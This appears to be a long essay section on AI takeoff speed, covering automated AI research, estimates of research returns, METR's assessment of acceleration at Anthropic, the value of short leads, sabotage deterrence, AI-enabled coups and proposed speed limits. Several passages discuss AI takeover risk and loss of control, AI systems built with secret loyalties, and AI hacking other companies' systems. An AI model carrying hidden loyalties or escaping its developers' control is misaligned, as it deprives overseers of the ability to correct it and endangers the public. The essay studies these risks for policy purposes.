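### Should AGI come soon?

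The expectation of gradual progress also led to a new argument that AGI should come soon. In a footnote to its 2023 statement, OpenAI wrote that many of its staff thought the safest combination was short timelines and a slow takeoff. Most people who worry about AI, by contrast, would like more time before AGI arrives.

One argument is that a slow takeoff is safer than a fast one, and more likely if AGI comes early. The world has fewer chips now than it will have later, so the first AGI would have less spare hardware to spread onto. There are also only a few leading companies, most of them Western and at least somewhat concerned about safety, and they could agree to slow down more easily than a larger and more varied group. Finally, a month during the takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because researchers can then study very powerful systems directly and governments tend to regulate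 what they can already see.

Whether hurrying is worthwhile depends on how likely it is to lengthen the takeoff and how much the extra months are worth. Suppose hurrying brings AGI forward by six months and makes the takeoff three months longer. If a month during the takeoff is worth three ordinary months, the world gives up six ordinary months and gains the equivalent of nine. But hurrying may fail to lengthen the takeoff, and then the six months are lost. On these figures, it has to succeed at least two thirds of the time (6/9) to be worth trying. If a month during the takeoff is worth ten ordinary months, it needs to succeed only one time in five (6/30).

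The argument is weakest on how likely the strategy is to succeed. Takeoff speed may depend mostly on the technology, and a company cannot choose a slow takeoff by moving quickly. If better algorithms alone can drive an intelligence explosion, a smaller stock of chips may do little to slow it. AI companies have also paid for a rapid expansion of chip production, which adds to the hardware available when any later breakthrough comes. The hope that a few leading companies could coordinate easily matters only if they do coordinate, and hurrying gives each of them a reason not to. By the argument's own reasoning, long timelines with a slow takeoff would be safer still, because people would have extra time both before and during the takeoff.

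## Has automated AI research made a fast takeoff likely again?

Deep learning has progressed smoothly, but mostly in years when people did nearly all of the research. AI now does a growing share of it. Alan Chan and colleagues give figures for Anthropic in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* AI wrote over 80 percent of the code that the company approved in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. Anthropic also estimated that AI completed 26 percent of the company's research and development in August with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 percent in March. That estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact figure is not very reliable, but the rise is very steep.

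### A company full of AI researchers

In the modern argument, a company trains an AI that can do a researcher's job and then runs a great many copies of it. The copies look for better algorithms, code and training data, and use them to train a better AI, which takes over the research. As in Drexler's picture of AI services, no program needs to rewrite its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people and automated tests can also be part of this loop.

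An AI company could run millions of copies. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a human researcher a working day. Chan and colleagues divide the first number by the second and get the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or anywhere from 2 million to 200 million if the estimate of tokens per day's work is off by a factor of ten. The leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers. The calculation assumes that an expert-level AI needs no more computing power than today's models, and that OpenAI uses all of its capacity for research instead of serving customers.

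This argument is a new form of the old hardware overhang argument, because the chips already exist when the first automated AI researcher is built. It doesn't depend on a missing insight or a team that nobody has noticed. It focuses on software because a company can use a better AI almost as soon as it has trained it, whereas making better chips requires new factories.

Tom Davidson's 2023 model of a takeoff lasting a few years was an early formal version. It covered spending on chips, research into better chips, and the period when AI does only part of the work. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden considered only what happens to software once AI does all of the research. They imagined a company replacing each human researcher with 30 equally able AIs that think 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much thinking.

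### When does research speed itself up?

A larger workforce doesn't guarantee acceleration, because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), a paper from Forethought, expresses the balance between these effects as r, the number of times software capability doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Once AI does all the research, software that is twice as good supplies twice as much research effort. Progress then accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. r serves much the same purpose as recalcitrance in Bostrom's equation, but researchers can try to estimate it from data.

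Suppose r is 0.7. Total effort then has to grow 2.7-fold for software to double (2^(1/0.7) ≈ 2.7), so each doubling takes 2.7 times as much work as the one before. The workforce is only twice as large, so the doubling takes about 1.35 times as long. If r is 1.5, each doubling takes only 1.6 times as much work, and the doubled workforce finishes it in 0.79 times as long. If the first doubling takes six months in each case, the later ones take:

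| Doubling | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 8.1 months | 6 months | 4.8 months |
| Third | 10.9 months | 6 months | 3.8 months |
| Fourth | 14.6 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| Fifth | 19.7 months | 6 months | 2.4 months |
| Tenth | Over 7 years | 6 months | About 3 weeks |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as good. They take 27 years when r is 0.7, five years when it is 1, and 26 months when it is 1.5. AI does all of the research in every column, so full automation is not enough on its own to cause an explosion.

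If r stayed at 1.5, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 29 months. It can't stay there, because there is a limit to what a fixed stock of chips can do, however good the software is. Nobody knows how far software can improve before r drops below 1.

### Estimates of r

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for three areas of AI research. Their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, which would mean acceleration in all three. But two of the three 90 percent intervals extended below 1, and the widest ran from 0.38 to 2.7.

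Chan and colleagues averaged these results to estimate how fast an explosion would be. They assumed that the first doubling of software efficiency would take four and a half months, as it does today, and that each later doubling would take 76 percent as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as it is now.

That explosion would look unremarkable at first. On the same assumptions, software would double about 3.7 times in the first year, compared with 2.7 times without acceleration. A larger speedup that year would have to come from the sudden arrival of millions of new researchers, which this calculation leaves out.

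The estimates of r also have weaknesses that are hard to correct. Computing power grew rapidly over the period they cover, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from more chips, which would make the estimates too high. They mostly leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make them too low. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each area, which is a crude measure. Economists have checked the underlying equations mainly against technologies that improve by a few percent a year, and an intelligence explosion would be far outside that range.

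### Can they manage with the same chips?

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and large tests use a lot of chips. In 2024 OpenAI spent about 90 percent of its research computing on experiments and 10 percent on final training runs, according to estimates that Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues cite in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). A company that suddenly had millions of researchers would still have the same number of chips for their experiments.

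How much this matters depends on whether extra thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Suppose thinking accounts for one third of research output and experiments for two thirds, and more of one can partly make up for a shortage of the other. Davidson and Houlden's 900-fold increase in thinking would then raise output about tenfold (900^(1/3) ≈ 9.7). If every idea needed its own large experiment, output would barely rise.

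Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle this with data from AI companies, but their two models gave opposite answers. In the baseline model, thinking was a good substitute for computing power, so an intelligence explosion could happen. In the other, which allowed for experiments that have to grow along with the largest AI systems, thinking could hardly replace computing power at all. Ho and Whitfill found that allowing for limited computing power cut the returns to research about threefold. Dividing their central estimates by three gives a range of 0.4 to 0.6, well below the point at which progress accelerates.

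Researchers can often learn from small experiments, as they did when they used scaling laws to predict the performance of large models, and millions of AI researchers might get much better at this. This is a stronger reply than the point that better algorithms let experiments use less compute. If those algorithms reduce the compute needed for the largest training runs in the same proportion, companies will train larger systems, and a realistic experiment will still take up the same share of their chips.

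It is unclear how much researchers can learn from small experiments, because some of the most valuable discoveries, including the transformer, help large systems much more than small ones. In the extreme case, progress would stop completely because each new algorithm would need more chips than the company had. Cunningham and colleagues suggest, more hopefully, that researchers found algorithms suited to huge systems because they expected to have the chips for them. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers might look for other kinds of algorithms and find them. The available data can't distinguish between these explanations, so the compute objection is a serious reason to doubt a software-only explosion, but it doesn't rule one out.

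The largest training runs also take time, sometimes three months or more, and another million researchers would not shorten a run that had already begun. Companies can avoid part of this delay by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best public evidence on whether AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed staff in about fifteen sessions and examined employee surveys and internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models for the work.

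METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were close to 1.3 or 3.

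The speed-up was only 1.4-fold when METR included models from every developer. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, they could distort the measured change at Anthropic.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though it was very unsure. If Anthropic is moving at 1.9 times its old pace, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without AI the company would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. METR saw no obvious bottleneck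 to further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and did so for most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but it said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. The assessment is therefore stronger evidence than a company's own claim, but weaker than a study that other researchers could repeat.

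A doubling of the pace also doesn't show that an explosion has begun. Better tools can make a team twice as fast once and leave it at that speed for years. In an explosion, the pace would keep rising, but METR measured only one average rate over about a year. A second measurement in 2027 would be much more informative.

Anthropic's safety policy calls for extra precautions once AI-driven acceleration passes a threshold the company has set. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have passed the threshold. On 10 November, five days after the review was published, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this judgement on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress,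 not on what it had observed from current models.

### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

People at METR and elsewhere have tried to estimate how far AI is from an acceleration that would continue without more staff or chips. They avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" because, according to METR's July 2026 note, some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research and others only for research that AI does entirely alone.

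Cunningham and colleagues note that software efficiency has roughly tripled each year while companies have also roughly tripled the staff and chips they use for research. If staff and chips stopped growing, better AI would have to nearly triple research output every year just to maintain that pace. A year of software progress adds about seven points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, so each point would have to raise research output by about 15 percent.

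Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual productivity gain at about 9 percent per point of model score. Anthropic's staff reported in April 2026 that AI made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues compared this with early 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all and the best Claude model scored 16 points lower than the one they used for comparison. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). On these figures the loop can't yet sustain itself, though the gain per point has probably been growing.

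The conclusion depends heavily on poorly known numbers. One estimate they cite has software efficiency improving tenfold a year instead of threefold. With everything else unchanged, that lowers the requirement to about 7 percent a point, which AI has already met. But Cunningham and colleagues think staff very probably overstated the fourfold gain. Research also depends on more than staff. If staff work accounts for a third of research output, the gain is about 3 percent a point, a fifth of the original requirement.

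In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the gap is that large or larger. He says the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. In his view, progress gets harder as researchers use up the easy ideas, and keeping the same pace takes exponentially more resources, so better AI may only offset the growing difficulty. He also thinks that real research is much harder than the tests on which AI does well, and that impressive figures about AI's output overstate how much it contributes to progress.

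His point about output has some support. At Anthropic, the amount of code each engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, wrote a post about this giving his personal view, and one reader commented that AI lets a team test more product ideas but the team finds good ones about as often as before. So an eightfold rise in code can come with a much smaller rise in useful results.

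Naam also wrote, in September, that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's assessment, published about five weeks later, is evidence against a flat trend, but a doubling is still far from a runaway. Naam expects AI to improve extremely quickly by the standards of almost any other technology, and he admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it, but he disagrees that it will soon explode.

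### Judgement and weak links

A researcher also has to decide what to try, and it is hard to train an AI to do this because the quality of a decision may not be clear for months. There is some evidence that models are improving. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, models from 2025 did better half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time in April 2026. But GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

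In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research is easier to score than most work. A company can measure how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. It could also train a model only on text written up to 1700 and see whether the model discovers general relativity. One critic objected that the hard part is turning a vague goal into a measure that an AI can't cheat. Patel answers that general improvements show up on many measures at once.

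That answer makes a convincing case that people could recognise a better AI, but a weaker one that they could do so with little compute. To find out whether a new training method produces a model that passes a test like the one about general relativity, someone has to train a large model with it, which uses the same scarce chips as any other big experiment.

Economists are more concerned with the parts of research that AI can't do at all. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research as a set of interdependent tasks, where more of one can't fully replace another. In the strictest case, if people still have to do 5 percent of the work, research can go at most 20 times as fast, however many AIs do the rest. If software improvements only make AI cheaper to run, the company can run more copies and get closer to that limit. If they make AI more capable, people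 might have to do only 1 percent of the work, which would raise the limit to 100 times. For an intelligence explosion to last, AI therefore has to keep taking over new tasks.

Weak links also make temporary spurts likely. Suppose training an AI involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient makes the whole job about 1.8 times as efficient (1/0.55), and even an infinite improvement could only double overall efficiency. Progress would accelerate rapidly during the improvement, then stall. Cunningham and colleagues think such spurts are likely, and that AI may advance rapidly in software and mathematics well before it does in messier work.

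Patel agrees that AI is still worse than people at almost everything in the economy. He says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. He expects AI that is narrowly good at AI research to close that gap by making as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. Narrow research skill could produce general ability in this way, since the transformer began as a method for translation and turned out to be useful for nearly everything. But the automated researchers would have to find ideas that are as widely useful, and so far AI has been best at improving things that are easy to measure.

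### What forecasters expect

In August 2025, METR asked AI experts and forecasters with outstanding records whether AI's effective computing power, which combines more chips with better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20 percent chance and the median forecaster 8 percent. In May 2026, Anthropic's Jack Clark gave a 60 percent chance that an AI would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. The questions differ, but Clark's answer suggests that expectations have moved quickly, at least inside AI companies.

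Christiano's forecast is more striking because he had made the best-known case for a slow takeoff. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a podcast interview published on 16 November, he said there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. He used "superintelligence" to mean AI so much better than people at almost everything that they would have very little chance of competing with or controlling it. He put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at closer to 10 percent than 1 percent. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but spoke as a private citizen.

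Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, who published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, have also predicted a fast software explosion. Their method relies less on r, according to Davidson and Houlden. Kokotajlo's group estimates how long human researchers would need to reach superhuman AI without AI's help, and then how much AI would speed them up. If people needed 20 years and AI made them 20 times as fast, the work would take one year. This avoids the difficult measurement of r but requires two estimates that are at least as hard to check.

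Ege Erdil of Mechanize has long defended much slower forecasts. In a November 2023 discussion on LessWrong, Kokotajlo's median estimate was four years until AI could do 99 percent of fully remote jobs, while Erdil's was forty. Kokotajlo's four years end in late 2027, and AI is still some way from that threshold. It can't yet replace a video editor, for example. Erdil's estimate looks harder to defend now that AI does so much of the work at AI companies, though coding is unusually easy to automate because a computer can check the results.

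Their disagreement depends partly on data. Erdil and his colleagues at Mechanize have argued that progress could stall for lack of good training data, which more researchers can't produce just by thinking. Patel and a Princeton student, Jerry Han, compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in initial training than better designs did. That seems to support Erdil, but most of the improvement came from better ways of filtering text and generating artificial text, which is work AI could take over from researchers. The study covers only the initial stage of training. Learning to run a business or a laboratory may require records of people doing it or long experience of trying, both of which are much scarcer than text.

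### A steep curve or a change of mind?

Christiano's one-in-three chance does not contradict his main argument from 2018, although it sounds like the fast takeoff he argued against then. He had said that AI would be mediocre at improving AI before it was great at it. If METR is right, AI has reached the mediocre stage and is already contributing to a pace of progress about twice the old one. In the table of doublings, progress with an r of 1.5 never jumps. Each doubling is only about a fifth shorter than the last, yet the tenth takes just three weeks. If superintelligence arrived in late 2027 at the end of such a curve, the takeoff would be continuous in Christiano's sense.

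His forecast about the economy is much harder to defend, because superintelligence in late 2027 would leave too little time for the four-year doubling of world output that he expected first. The forecast could still come true if superintelligence took several years to transform the economy. It would need factories, robots and power stations, and governments might limit its use. World output could then double over, say, the four years to 2032, and again in the following year. But the forecast would then be much less reassuring, because most of the transformation would come after the most dangerous systems existed instead of before.

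His expectation that the world would already be strange before superintelligence arrived has proved more accurate. AI has solved famous mathematical problems, hacked other companies' systems and taken over much of the work at the companies that develop it. People have had warnings, though more from laboratories and security teams than from economic statistics.

Christiano's new forecast gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence arrives within twelve months, which could happen even if progress stays perfectly smooth. He long gave the same odds to a fast takeoff, but that estimate was about the shape of the takeoff, whenever it came. The biggest change is in how much time he expects people to have. In 2018 he hoped that researchers and policymakers would have a few years to respond, but if the one-in-three case comes true, they have until about November 2027.

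## Would a fast takeoff today give one project a decisive lead?

A fast takeoff today would begin with several companies only weeks or months apart. At the current pace of progress, a lead that short gives little advantage. But a September 2026 summary of *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* warns that an explosion could turn modest leads in AI capability into decisive ones. Chan's co-authors on the paper include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jack Clark.

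They argue that checks on power within and between states, companies and branches of government work only while nobody can vastly out-think and out-execute everyone else. They give cyberspace as an example of where a small military lead could become decisive, and rivals who expect this may attack first. But AI could become superhuman in a few fields long before the rest, and experiments, supply chains and regulation could delay its effects. The technology could also spread, and some advances may help defenders more than attackers.

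Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare in advance, since an intelligence explosion would move faster than ordinary lawmaking. Governments could require companies to report how much of their research AI does, and could place auditors inside them, much as American nuclear regulators have inspectors at power stations. They could also develop ways to slow automated research and to verify that other countries are keeping to an agreement. To protect checks on power, they could require government AI to follow the law, and could give citizens AI tools for detecting abuses.

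### What a short lead is worth

If two projects follow the same path, a short lead gives the leader these advantages:

| Capability doubles every | Lead of one month | Lead of three months |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 1.06 times | 1.2 times |
| 4.5 months | 1.2 times | 1.6 times |
| Month | 2 times | 8 times |
| Two weeks | 4.5 times | About 90 times |
| Week | About 20 times | About 8,000 times |

In Chan and colleagues' illustrative explosion, the doubling time of software efficiency falls from four and a half months to about two weeks. A three-month lead would then mean a 90-fold advantage in efficiency instead of a 1.6-fold one. If chips and software count equally, a follower would need 90 times as many chips to make up the difference, rather than 1.6 times as many.

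In 2014, Christiano thought a billion-dollar team would need a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the world. Even a 90-fold increase is far below that, though today's leading companies would need less than a 10,000-fold increase because they spend much more than a billion dollars.

The advantage would also be temporary. Software progress on a fixed stock of chips would eventually slow, and a follower on the same path would reach the same level three months later. To make its advantage last, the leader would have to use those three months to do something such as stopping the follower.

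### What could widen or close the gap

Companies can widen a lead by keeping their best models private. Anthropic already has an internal model that scores higher than any public one, and a company could automate much of its research with such a model before outsiders noticed. Keeping a model private also prevents distillation, in which a rival trains a model on the outputs of a better one. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, it hid the full reasoning from users. Pachocki (2026) explains in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI did this mainly to keep the reasoning useful for monitoring, and secondarily to prevent distillation.

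Computing power could widen the gap further, because chips can now run AI researchers as well as experiments. A company with three times as many chips as its rival can run three times as many AI researchers and give each one as much computing power for experiments as the rival does. Pachocki adds that important advances in algorithms tend to go along with access to compute. A rival that copies the leader's current methods might therefore still fall behind on the next ones.

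A rival could close much of the gap overnight by stealing the leader's model. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) reports that the security start-up Hacktron broke into OpenAI in July 2026 by taking over two employees' accounts. Getting into staff accounts is much easier than copying a model's weights, but a national intelligence agency would have far greater resources than a start-up. A thief with a tenth of the victim's chips could run only a tenth as many AI researchers. If capability doubles every two weeks, that is equivalent to being about seven weeks behind.

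Employees who change jobs also carry ideas to rivals, as Hanson pointed out in 2008. They may carry less as AI does more of the research, because fewer people will know in detail why a method works. But rivals can find the same things independently. In early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The two companies made this secret and potentially very powerful discovery at almost the same time.

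Most of the forces that keep leads short work at human speed. If a rival needs two months to hear about a method and copy it, that delay limits the leader's advantage to a factor of about 1.4 at today's rate of software progress. If progress sped up to a doubling every two weeks, the limit would be a factor of about 20. The close competition of recent years is therefore weak evidence that leads would stay small in a fast takeoff. Theft is the main force that can work faster, because a thief can copy a finished model without understanding how it was made.

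### What could a leader do with three months?

Better software would not by itself let a company or country dominate others. Cotra suggests measuring a takeoff by progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. If AI took over all the intellectual work in these fields, how many years of progress at the old pace would they make in one calendar year? A lead in AI would then be worth:

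| Speed-up in physical technology | Lead of one month | Lead of three months |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10 months | 2.5 years |
| 100 times | 8 years | 25 years |
| 1,000 times | 83 years | 250 years |

In 2019 Kokotajlo claimed that at several points in history, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it was 30 years earlier. By that standard, a project with a three-month lead would need to make 30 years of progress in those three months, which is 120 times the normal speed. It would also need enough factories to use the new designs. METR's evidence of faster progress at Anthropic doesn't show that this is possible, since it concerns well-specified tasks on computers.

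The order of events also matters. On the fast view Cotra describes, physical technology hardly changes at first, then advances by centuries within months, weeks or even days, so rivals would see few new machines before it was too late. On the slow view, some of the changes would be visible before AI could fully replace scientists. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the danger expect automated science to speed up research only modestly, or merely keep it from slowing down.

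Cyberattacks are the most plausible shortcut, because they need no new factories. But software can also help repair software, so Chan and colleagues think defence might keep pace with attack, although human organisations could slow the defenders. The group worries more about biology, where a virus spreads by itself but a vaccine has to be manufactured and given to people one at a time.

A short lead can be useful without making anyone dominant. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* defends even a brief American lead because it gives companies and the government time to strengthen their defences before dangerous capabilities spread. Something like this happened after the cryptography discovery, when Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government first and withheld their methods, and a larger group of technology companies urged a rapid move to newer standards. Mowshowitz (2026),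 in *AI #197*, thought such surprises would be much more frightening if American companies with closed models did not have a large lead.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Other states might act before seeing how a leader used its three months. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to sabotage any project that threatens to dominate them. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

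They point out that even a tenfold speed-up from automated research would fit a decade of AI development into a year. A state that controlled the result might gain what they call a strategic monopoly, which closely resembles Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage. To gain that monopoly, the state would have to overcome nuclear deterrence, for instance by tracking every missile submarine and mobile launcher or by shooting down the missiles.

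A rival would have reason to stop such a project whether or not its owner could control the AI, because either outcome could threaten the rival's survival. The rival could begin by spying, then tamper with the training, hack a data centre's cooling system and, as a last resort, bomb the building. Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. They think a leader would find it hard to escape. Building data centres underground could take three to five times as long, and rivals could sabotage the construction in the meantime.

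They therefore oppose a US congressional commission's proposal for a Manhattan Project to build superintelligence. Satellites would spot the site, and China would have little reason to wait for the result.

They also revive the old claim that people may have only one chance. Nobody can safely run repeated full-scale tests of the later stages of automated research, so they think AI developers who go at full speed would very probably lose control. They propose continuous oversight and do not expect anyone to solve the problem once and for all.

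Deterrence has serious weaknesses of its own. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats it as a promising alternative to racing, but one that would slow progress without stopping it for good and could lead to war. If AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, missile attacks would be the only threat left.

An explosion driven by software would also be hard to see, because it could take place in existing data centres, and satellite images can't show whether the chips there are being used to serve customers or to do AI research. States can't deter a project they don't know about. Hendrycks and colleagues propose measures that look more like arms control than a race with one winner: states would make their data centres more transparent, agree on the steps of escalation in advance and build the centres far from cities.

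### A small group with a large computer

A group that wants to take over its own country may need a much smaller lead than one that wants to take over the world. It has to overcome only one set of institutions, and may already control some of them. Chan and colleagues warn that people with private or secret access to the strongest models could use those models to persuade key decision-makers. In the longer run, if a government automates its main functions, an attempt to seize power would need the cooperation of fewer people.

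They cite *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Davidson and colleagues worried about AI workforces loyal only to a leader, AI systems with secret loyalties that their makers built in, and powerful capabilities that only a few people can use.

This undermines Bostrom's point that people who seize power together then have to fear one another. If AI can do the work of fifty-five of sixty plotters, the remaining five have fewer colleagues to fear, and fewer people can refuse an order.

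Some company leaders acknowledge the danger. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, ranked AI companies as the next risk after authoritarian governments, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He mentioned their data centres, expertise and influence over up to hundreds of millions of users. Pachocki fears an extreme concentration of power once a few people with a large computer can do what used to take thousands of experts.

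### Securing the labs first

Bostrom hoped that the leading project would use its lead to work on safety. Christiano doubts that today's companies could do so, because someone might steal their technology first. He told Patel in November 2026 that the companies should pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets. Otherwise, he said, China could steal a superintelligence during an intelligence explosion, and it would then be too risky for the American companies to slow down, even if they saw their models going wrong.

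Suppose a company is three months ahead and needs one month for safety work. If it spends two months on security, it still has the month it needs. If it skips security, suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a thief steals its model, which would leave it no lead for safety work. The example assumes that the new security would work, which is uncertain against a state determined to steal the model.

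Christiano thinks the time would matter a lot, since he doesn't give any single current method better than even odds of controlling a superintelligence. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes him doubting that companies assess risk well enough to notice when things start to go wrong.

Security measures that keep spies out also make a lead last longer and leave a few insiders with sole control of the strongest models. Rival states and the insiders' fellow citizens would both have more to fear. Placing independent auditors in the companies could reduce this problem without giving the models away.

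### Agreed speed limits

A company that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes the companies' choice between that and risking a loss of control. In a mathematical model that Clark summarised in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), the outcome depends on trust. Two firms with little trust in each other always race to disaster. With moderate trust, they might stop at once or race to disaster, and with high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. They can also sustain a stop if each can detect quickly enough that the other has broken it.

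In July 2026 about 1,337 employees of the main Western AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development, according to Import AI. Two months later Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. But OpenAI was still directing its research towards AI that improves itself, because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier. He also thought people would need powerful AI to defend themselves against other AI.

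Amodei made a more detailed proposal. He argued in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) then outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and outside evaluators working inside companies, and would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still opposed a general pause, partly because he didn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

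Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) contrasts this with the much longer wait that Amodei wants in law.

A fixed wait slows development only a little when each model takes many months to build, but a lot if AI makes the rest of the work very fast. Even if an AI could design and train its successor instantly, a 90-day wait would allow about four generations a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 14-day wait 26. Companies could respond by making each generation a bigger step or by repeatedly improving one model, so the law would need a good definition of a new model.

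*Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 employees to safety work. The delay is longer than some of Anthropic’s recent leads over OpenAI, so the company could lose first place unless OpenAI slows down too.

These plans respond to the same danger as MIRI's pivotal act: someone else will soon build an unsafe AI. In a pivotal act, the leader uses its AI to stop everyone else. Pachocki and Amodei want limits that also apply to the leader, and governments could introduce them before anyone has a superintelligence. Sabotage by rival states is closer to a pivotal act because it stops projects by force, but the states that are behind would carry it out with weapons they already have.

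### Who would set the limits?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was trying to shape the rules in its own favour, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already objected that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. He agreed that commercial competition was dangerous, but asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.

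The objection has some force, because the leader keeps its place if every company has to slow down equally. But a speed limit also stops its advantage from growing. If software efficiency kept doubling every four and a half months, a three-month lead would remain a 1.6-fold advantage instead of growing to 90-fold. Whether the rules are fair depends on who writes and enforces them, which is a good reason not to leave them to Anthropic. But Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could also let a government slow down every company except its favourite.

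Another objection is that America can't slow down unless China does, and that China won't. Thompson (2026) reports in *How China Thinks About AI* that many people in the industry said this after admitting they were not experts on China. Hendrycks and colleagues are sceptical of a halt for different reasons. They think armies want the capabilities that would trigger it, and that a treaty would be worthless unless each side could verify what the other was doing.

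*AI 2040*, a plan by Kokotajlo and his co-authors, tries to answer this by having the United States and China make their AI research highly transparent to each other (discussed in a Lawfare podcast). When Kokotajlo debated Erdil in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert, while Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that they still agreed America should stop antagonising China if it will need a global treaty.

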